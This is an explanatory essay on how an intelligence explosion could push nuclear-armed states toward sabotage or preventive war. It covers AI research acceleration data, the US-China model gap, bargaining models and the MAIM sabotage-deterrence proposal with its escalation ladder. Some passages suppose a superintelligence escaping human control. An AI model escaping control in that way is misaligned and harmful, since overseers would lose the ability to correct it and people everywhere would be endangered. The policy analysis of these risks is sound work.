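# Sabotage, preventive war and nuclear deterrence between great powers during an intelligence explosion

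## The problem: a fast shift in power between nuclear-armed states

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that could follow once AI systems do most AI research. Today people design each new system, with growing help from existing ones. If AI systems took over that work, each generation would help build its successor faster than human researchers could, and the successor would be better still at building the next. Writers on the subject usually distinguish two stages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

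This process might take place entirely within one country. If the state ahead in AI (the leader) and the state behind it (the laggard) both have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do, the laggard may fear permanent subordination and attack while it still can. The leader may use its advantage to hold the laggard back or to take away its nuclear deterrent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a person. Experiments would still need time on scarce chips, so research as a whole would speed up by far less than a millionfold. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

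Suppose a rival state, the laggard, trails the leader by seven months, and both move at the same ordinary pace until the leader automates its research. The laggard needs seven more months to reach that point. In that time the leader, at ten times the old pace, makes 70 months of ordinary progress, so its lead grows from seven months to almost six years even though the laggard has not slowed down. With a twofold speed-up, the lead would grow only to 14 months. This calculation overstates the lead, since it assumes that the whole speed-up arrives at once and that the laggard learns nothing from the leader's work. Still, a laggard could probably tolerate a 14-month gap but might consider a 70-month gap intolerable.

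### Has the feedback loop begun?

An intelligence explosion has begun in a weak sense, because AI now speeds up the work of the people who build AI. The size of the speedup is disputed, and most of the figures come from the AI companies themselves.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published figures on AI coding at the company in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a recurring internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. The speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and Anthropic had filed to go public days before publishing them. The eightfold figure is the weakest. Anthropic's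 *When AI builds itself* calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

The most thorough outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the conclusions quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR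 was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train a model) did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic may also tune its models more heavily for its internal tests, a concern that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised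 about an earlier jump in the same index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

Staff estimates are of very little use in measuring how much AI raises productivity. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a smaller Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A person who writes code 12 times faster still sits in meetings and waits for experiments, so their overall productivity rises by less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as AI help worth as much as having every employee do everything, including thinking and talking,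 four times faster. It considers a gain that large very unlikely for the models Anthropic had in the spring.

Public data show no recent acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks this progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Thezvi argues that the acceleration appears only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased internal models. That may well be right, and it matters for the risk of war because a rival government without spies in the laboratory sees mainly the steady public trend. Official statements may not help that government much either. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put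 its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "intelligence recursion", for fully autonomous AI research, which nobody reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The direction of progress should worry a laggard. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, although it changed its mind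 about the bottlenecks several times and says it is not confident. A twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks at one company is far short of a tenfold speed-up across a whole field, but it is more than METR's own team had expected to find, according to thezvi.

### How far apart are the United States and China?

The Chinese AI models on the market are about six to nine months behind the American ones. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Newer American models and tighter chip controls might stretch that to nine. The gap has been similar over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's data, every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven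 months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested another leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported.

Comparisons of test scores disagree more about the size of the gap than comparisons of dates do. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles (81.1 points against 83.4). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that the distance between the top models had "closed almost completely". But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, cited by Tom's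 Hardware, the leading Chinese model scored 47 in November against 65 for the leading American one, a shortfall of 28%. When both sides already do well on a test, a gap of a few points can represent months of work, so the lag in time is the better guide to who would automate research first.

The time lag between American and Chinese AI measures only how long Chinese developers take to match an American benchmark score with a model that outsiders can test. It leaves out unreleased models, the number of chips each country could use to run automated researchers, and how well each military uses AI. Part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If an American company kept its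 best models secret during an intelligence explosion, it would cut off some of that flow, which would also widen the gap.

Governments also act on the gap they believe exists. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win, even though evaluations had shown Chinese models behind for the past year. Qian found no one there who would say how large a lead would make them feel safe. There is little reason to expect the trailing state to be calmer.

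### Deterrence and what could undo it

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack is not worth making. A state can deter by denial, which means convincing the opponent that the attack would fail. For example, it can bury its missiles under concrete, or spread an AI project over many sites so that no single raid could stop it. A state can also deter by punishment, which means threatening to inflict so much damage afterwards that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off.

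Nuclear deterrence between great powers rests mostly on the threat of punishment, which is credible only if the weapons survive. A state has a secure second strike when it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. This requires forces that an enemy cannot find or destroy all at once, such as submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers. It also requires working nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. Two nuclear powers live under mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. A disarming first strike would end this condition by destroying or disabling so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival could not retaliate effectively. If leaders think such a strike is possible, a crisis becomes unstable, because each side gains by going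 first once war looks likely.

Preventive and preemptive attacks differ in motive and timing, but people often confuse them. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. For example, it could bomb a data centre because the research done there might, in some years, reveal the position of its submarines. A state attacks preemptively when it believes a rival is about to strike, for example by launching its missiles because its satellites seem to show the enemy preparing to fire. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a secluded American compound for building superintelligence as vulnerable to "preemptive attack", though the danger they have in mind is what the compound might later produce.

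An intelligence explosion would also make preventive war more like preemptive war. At ten times the ordinary pace of research, a weapon two years away would be about ten weeks away if factories and tests could keep up, which is very uncertain. A government that would normally have years to watch, negotiate and build countermeasures would then face nearly the same pressure as in a preemptive crisis.

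### Two paths to war

On one path, the laggard attacks the leader's AI project because it believes the leader is close to automating AI research. It expects this to give the leader what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, can resist. The laggard's means of resistance will be weaker next year, so it acts now, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a kinetic attack (physical destruction, for example by missiles or drones) on the data centres. Whatever the leader's ambitions, the laggard may also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI and that the harm will cross borders. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But an actual attack risks war, because it hits a nuclear-armed state on its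 own soil or takes away an asset that state considers vital.

On the other path, the leader acts, perhaps by sabotaging rivals' projects to stay ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, already advises American policymakers to hold an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". The leader might also use AI to gain the means of a disarming first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list some candidates: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop any surviving missiles. Once the leader could disarm its rival, it could dictate terms without firing anything.

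The leader's and the laggard's incentives to attack reinforce each other. If the laggard expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, it has reason to attack the leader's AI project to survive, and to do so before the new capability works. The leader can foresee this, which gives it a reason to sabotage or disarm the laggard sooner. The leader's good intentions may not prevent this, because the same data centre can be used to design medicines or to find submarines, and the laggard cannot tell from outside which it will be used for. In the meantime, the laggard might disperse its nuclear forces or prepare to launch them on warning, which would make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

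Each link in this chain can be disputed. CNAS argues that AGI would not by itself bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to convert it into wealth and weapons at an acceptable cost and would sometimes fail. AGI might also arrive too gradually or be too well hidden for anyone to observe. Rivals might then leave the leader alone, or they might attack because of a rumour. Specialists disagree about the nuclear link in particular. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands, and whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

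### The kinds of evidence

No state has fought a war over another's progress in AI, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Theories of preventive war treat war as a failure of bargaining. They explain why a declining state might fight when both sides would do better with a deal, but not how likely any particular government is to do so. Arguments about deterrence rely heavily on comparisons with the nuclear age, and each comparison needs checking. The results of game models depend on their designers' assumptions. Players in crisis exercises know that nobody will die, so they may act differently from leaders in a real crisis.

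Engineers can estimate whether an attack on a data centre or a submarine force would work, but not whether a leader would order it. The nuclear record since 1945 includes leaders who considered attacking rising rivals, though the cases are few and the technology in them took years to advance. What governments say and do about AI today is the most direct evidence, but it is also the evidence they have most reason to conceal or to shape for an audience.

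## Theory of preventive war: when a shift in power leads to an attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both governments would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other cannot check, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will grow stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this problem can cause a war even when neither side is bluffing or mistaken about the other.

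Some historians explain Germany's conduct in 1914 as preventive war. They argue that German leaders expected Russia to grow, within a few years, too strong to defeat, and that no promise Russia made in 1914 could have bound it once it was much stronger. In an intelligence explosion, the state that is behind in AI might be in Germany's position, with months instead of years to decide.

### The commitment problem in numbers

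Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as political control of a region. Each values next year's stake at 0.9 of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the stake is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and would lose 1 from the fighting whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to that state.

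To avoid a war, the rising state can hand over everything at stake this year, which is worth 1. It cannot credibly offer more. Next year, when it is stronger, it will give the declining state only as much as that state could then get by fighting. So the declining state attacks if:

value of fighting now > everything today + 0.9 × value of fighting after the shift

In symbols, the condition is p₁V − c > 1 + δ × max(0, p₂V − c), where V is the whole stake (10), c is the cost of war, δ is the discount factor, and p₁ and p₂ are the declining state's chances of winning before and after the shift. The max term is 0 when the state expects to lose more by fighting than it would gain, because it then gives up the stake and gets nothing.

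| Chance of winning after the shift | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1, fighting next year will be worth nothing. The best peace is then worth 1, less than fighting now, so the state attacks. If the chance will fall only to 0.45, fighting next year will be worth 3.5. The best peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than fighting now, so the state does not attack.

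The war in the first row leaves both sides worse off than a permanent even split would. The split would be worth 5 to each side, while fighting is worth only 4 to each if the rising state also loses 1 from war. Both would agree to the split today, but the rising state would have a strong incentive to break the agreement next year.

The pace of the shift matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 took eight years, at 0.05 a year, peace would hold. The rising state would have to hand over 0.85 of the stake in the first year and a little less in each later year, which it could do. If the whole fall came in one year, the rising state could not hand over enough in time to prevent an attack. An intelligence explosion could therefore be dangerous even if it left the leader no stronger than slower progress would have.

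In the example, the possibility of nuclear retaliation raises the expected cost of war. With the large fall, any expected cost above 4 keeps the peace. If ordinary fighting still costs 1 and a nuclear war would cost 100, ten times everything in dispute, a chance of escalation just above 3% would be enough to deter the declining state. A government that thought the chance was 1% would still attack.

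The declining state might also fear something worse than losing the stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to AI and considers a laggard that expects the leader to use AI to threaten its national survival. If the laggard values that outcome at −10 instead of 0, the cost of war has to exceed 13 to keep the peace, more than three times the earlier threshold. Nuclear deterrence is weaker against a government that believes it already faces destruction.

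Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with a promise of restraint from the leading country, both of which AI makes worse. First, any penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh the gains from dominance, and a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Second, governments change, and a head of government who is sincere now may have a successor who is not, or may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Sacrifices meant to show sincerity do not easily solve this, because in Patell and Guest's game an aggressive country has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would make the same sacrifices.

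### When sabotage replaces war

The laggard could slow an AI project without winning a war. It would lose much less from sabotage than from a general war, but the sabotage might fail, and the leader could rebuild.

Suppose the two states split the stake evenly while their power is balanced, and the laggard gets nothing after the shift. A strike by the laggard has a 50% chance of success and would delay the shift by two years if it succeeded. Two more years of an even split are worth about 0.86 to the laggard, so the strike is worth half of that, 0.43. Striking makes sense only if the laggard's total losses from it, including from retaliation, are below 0.43. The leader could also persuade the laggard not to strike, since it can offer up to 0.5 more of this year's stake.

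A delay is worth far more if the laggard uses it to catch up. The even split would then continue indefinitely, which is worth 4.5 from next year on, so a strike with a 50% chance of success would be worth 2.25. The leader could not prevent such a strike even by conceding all of this year's stake. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, a 1% chance of escalation would deter a strike that only gains the laggard two years, but not one that lets it catch up.

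Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months, so even a short delay to the leader could let the laggard close the gap, provided it had the chips to use that time and could protect its own data centres from similar attacks. The leader might rebuild faster than before, because it would keep its researchers and most of what they had learned. The laggard could strike again, but each attack would give the leader more reason to disperse its computers and to retaliate, so a campaign could be harder and riskier than a single strike suggests.

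The example also leaves out dangers that the two states share. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to a game-theoretic model of the race, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

### Uncertainty about the rival's progress

So far the declining state has known exactly what was coming. Suppose instead that it sees only some chance of the large fall to 0.1 next year, and otherwise expects the odds to stay even. The more war costs, the more likely the fall must seem before the state fights. If war costs 1, the state fights once it puts the chance of the fall above about 17%. If war costs 3, it fights only above 44%. If war costs 4 or more, it does not fight even when it is certain of the fall.

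*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) treats the shift in power as something the rising state chooses by investing in new weapons. If its rival could see the investment clearly and credibly threatened to attack, the rising state would not invest, and there would be no war. War becomes possible when the rival cannot see clearly, because the rising state may invest in the hope of finishing in secret, and the rival may attack a state that is not building new weapons.

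This argument applies only partly to AI. A foreign government can see large data centres from space but not the algorithms or unreleased models inside them, so it could misjudge them and attack by mistake. The threat of attack may also be less effective at discouraging investment. Companies build AI mainly to make money, and a threat that would stop a pure weapons programme might not stop a project on which much of an economy depends.

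In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state watches another's weapons programme through imperfect intelligence. It can tolerate the programme while success seems distant and turn to war when it believes success is close. Their earlier model, in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), covers any new military technology. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. But war can also break out before either side has the technology, if both expect to fight once one of them gets it. A government that followed this logic would not wait for proof that its rival had superintelligence.

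An intelligence explosion would make waiting for better evidence more costly, because the whole shift might be over within a year.

Patell and Guest give a condition under which doubts about the leader's intentions lead to war. Let p be the probability that a currently restrained leader will become aggressive by the time it has overwhelming power. Let V be the laggard's loss if the leader then exploits that power, and c the laggard's loss from a preventive war. The laggard attacks if p exceeds c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, the laggard attacks once it puts the probability above 10%. If the war would be nuclear and almost as bad as domination, the laggard attacks only if it is nearly certain that the leader will become aggressive.

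In Patell and Guest's game, an attack always stops the leader. If an attack worked only half the time, the threshold for attacking would rise from 10% to 20%, because the laggard would suffer the same losses from attacking but remove only half the danger. The laggard is in danger only if overwhelming power through AI is technically possible, the leader is on course to get it, and the leader would use it to crush the laggard. A government that gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would put the danger at 12.5%. They therefore think that realistic uncertainty makes reassurance easier, since the leader only has to keep the laggard's estimate of the danger below the threshold.

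All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, considers this somewhat accurate for China but notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. It keeps the simplification because Washington would probably become more involved if China began sabotaging American projects. A rival may also not distinguish between an American company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, Google's AI company, as an extension of American state power. A company's promise to use its AI peacefully would then reassure Beijing only as far as Beijing trusted Washington.

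### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most direct attempt to apply this theory to the AI race is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would do to the politics between rival states. RAND, an American research organisation, published a later version of the paper. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables on which the RAND version bases its analysis:

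- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The first three variables correspond to terms in the bargaining model. A large, fast and lasting shift lowers the value of peace, an ineffective strike lowers the value of attacking, and retaliation adds to the damage the attacker suffers. The fourth drops the model's assumption that a stronger state always takes everything it can. Britain did not attack the United States when the American economy overtook its own in the nineteenth century, partly because it came to see a war between them as avoidable. The United States and China trust each other much less, but whichever fell behind would still have to consider what the other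 would demand.

According to the passages that Clark quotes, preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts AGI first. Leaders might gamble on war if they believed that the shift would be irrevocable and leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that they could avoid a general war that would end the same way. Each of these beliefs is possible, but a government would have to hold all of them at once.

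Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state that is behind is to attack to prevent a rival from gaining one. Much of the public discussion concentrates instead on an attack by the state that is behind.

The bargaining model supports their ranking. Suppose a leader with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war this year but expects the laggard to catch up and restore even odds next year. If war costs 1, fighting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the leader. The best peace gives it everything today and a discounted future, worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so it fights. War would have to cost the leader more than 8 to deter it, twice the cost that deters a laggard whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1.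 The leader can also see what its AGI does, while a laggard has to guess what its rival's future system will do. And AGI might lower the leader's cost of war, for example by improving its defences.

A leader also has reasons not to attack. It can try to keep its lead peacefully, such as by denying its rivals advanced chips. If it relied on attacks, it would have to stop every rival that came close, perhaps repeatedly, while a laggard would have to stop only one project if a single country is far ahead. If the rival has a secure second strike, the expected cost of war may be far above 8 for the leader too.

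The paper's conclusions changed little between versions. In their May 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash write that "preventive war" is more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly. The later *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", and both versions call the probability of war low. The new wording suits AI better because the first move might be a cyberattack or a single strike on a data centre. It also allows for the possibility that attacks are more common than wars.

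Other specialists disagree about how low the probability is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose deterring AI projects by sabotage, at the high end of the range, and an article by Burdette and other co-authors at the low end. The disagreement is largely about what leaders will believe about AI when they decide whether to attack, and bargaining theory takes those beliefs as given.

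Clark concludes from this that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but also gives them a motive to attack. He notes that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up. The RAND version also recommends making attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. That would work well against a laggard's raid on one or two sites. But if a leader attacked to preserve a monopoly, the laggard would need to have dispersed its data centres, and it may have fewer of them.

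### Is speed or ambiguity the greater danger?

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which no state knows how far its rivals have come or what they would do with their AI. This is almost the reverse of what follows if fast shifts cause wars, since slowing AI down should then make wars less likely. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Rivals assume the worst, she argues, because progress in AI is hidden in datasets, code and private computing clusters and can't be counted the way missiles can. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other.

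Kreps therefore favours fast development that other governments can observe. Published test results, the scale of training and the energy use of data centres could show them roughly where a project stood, without access to the model's code. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and by giving rivals similar forecasts. She concedes that secretive states could exploit the openness of others, and that governments might rely too heavily on flawed forecasts.

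Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, considers the speed of the race a danger in itself. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. If a state believed that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. Competition also leads companies to cut corners. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. A resulting accident could give a rival another reason to intervene.

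Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and on that timeline moving slowly would mean decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they would gain little by shortening it further.

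Brundage has the stronger case on preventive war. In the bargaining model, better information prevents a war only when it reassures the laggard. A laggard that wrongly fears a huge shift in power will calm down when it sees the leader's real progress. But if the shift really is huge, openness removes the doubt that was holding the laggard back. Even if both governments shared a perfect forecast of the leader's coming dominance, the laggard would still have a reason to attack. The forecast might deter the attack if it also showed a high risk of nuclear escalation, but it would not solve the commitment problem. A slower shift solves that problem by giving the leader time to compensate the laggard.

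Kreps is right that ambiguity can cause a war over a threat that doesn't exist, and a slow race in complete secrecy would prolong that danger. But her remedy works only if a fast race is also open, which looks doubtful given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted. The incentive to hide progress would probably be stronger if governments were competing as well as companies.

### How much does it matter who comes first?

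The case for preventive attack depends heavily on the idea that whoever gets AGI first gains an enormous and lasting advantage. The main argument is that a lead in AI compounds. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), illustrates what faster research could mean for weapons. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of ordinary progress by 2040. Before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired.

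The same paper also contains one of the better arguments against a first-mover advantage. Many of the national security experts interviewed for it described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Factories similarly first used electricity as a direct substitute for centralised mechanical power. A discovery in undersea sensing would not threaten submarines until the sensors had been built and placed in the ocean and people had been trained to use them. The laggard could use that time to copy the discovery or find a countermeasure.

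Being first to AGI may also be only part of the competition. RAND (2026) divides national competition in AI into five races, which include developing AGI, using AI for military power and adopting it throughout the economy. It argues that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that rushed to AGI could lose some of its advantage through its own failures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race, make its AI industry more resilient, and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

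These arguments are persuasive for AI that still needs people to put it to use. They are weaker for an intelligence explosion, because systems that could do research could probably also redesign factories, write military software and train staff. Physical construction and testing would still take time, and a government would still have to trust the results. But we cannot tell from past adoption rates how long those steps would take if AI did most of the planning. Pruet and colleagues found that none of their experts was confident of predicting the outcome.

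Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage. Fearon argued in the 2025 collection that AGI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, the leader could become much richer and stronger but still be unable to invade the laggard safely, so the laggard would have less reason to fear for its survival. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection adds that a state might still attack because it believes a disarming strike is coming, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

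If first-mover advantages are small, neither side has much reason to attack. If they are large but short-lived, the laggard can wait, as Patell and Guest point out, because it may catch up or gain strength elsewhere. The leader has a stronger motive to attack because its superiority will be brief and it has good reason to think that an attack could make it permanent. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more likely cause of a preventive war. Telling Chinese leaders that an American lead would soon fade might make them less likely to attack, but it would also warn American leaders that they had little time to act.

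## Deterrence by threatened sabotage: the MAIM proposal and its critics

A state leading in AI may hold back if it expects to be attacked for pulling decisively ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang comes from the AI data company Scale AI.

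Their argument has six steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower any rival, even a nuclear-armed one.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. Other states will therefore see an all-out race for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether they expect the racing state to succeed or to fail.
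4. Rivals can observe large AI projects and disable them.
5. So threatened states will disable them.
6. Every government can foresee this, so none will race.

The racing state's good intentions make little difference. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. Even America's allies would have reason to object, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten them too. To support step 4, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the size and heat of the data centres, the poor security at most AI companies, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

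Most of the criticism concerns steps 5 and 6, which do not follow from the earlier steps alone. A threatened state will attack only if it fears the rival project more than the consequences of attacking. The racing state will hold back only if it believes the threat and expects to lose more from sabotage than it could gain by winning.

### Is MAIM a description or a recommendation?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default situation, because AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have a motive to attack them. They also claim that governments should preserve this situation and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurs the descriptive claim with the prescriptive one. A government could accept the first and still reject the second, for example by trying to make its data centres invulnerable.

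The descriptive claim is only partly true at present. AI projects are vulnerable, but deterrence also requires that someone make a threat and that the other side notice it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, which makes MAIM a forecast about how governments will come to think. They expect views to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930.

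Oscar Delaney, in the IAPS analysis, tried to put a number on the forecast. He restated the argument as three claims about a United States that is ahead of China, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
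- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one researcher's guesses, and not every such confrontation would end in war. But even in the 25% of cases, China may have to carry out attacks before Washington gives way, whereas a fully convincing threat would work without any attack.

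Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown by the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Someone who thinks developers will probably lose control of a superintelligence built in haste might accept a considerable risk of war to slow the race, but someone who expects them to keep control and would welcome American dominance would not.

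### The escalation ladder and the conditions for stability

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the least to the most provocative:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for instance on the systems that power or cool a data centre.
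4. Kinetic attacks on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

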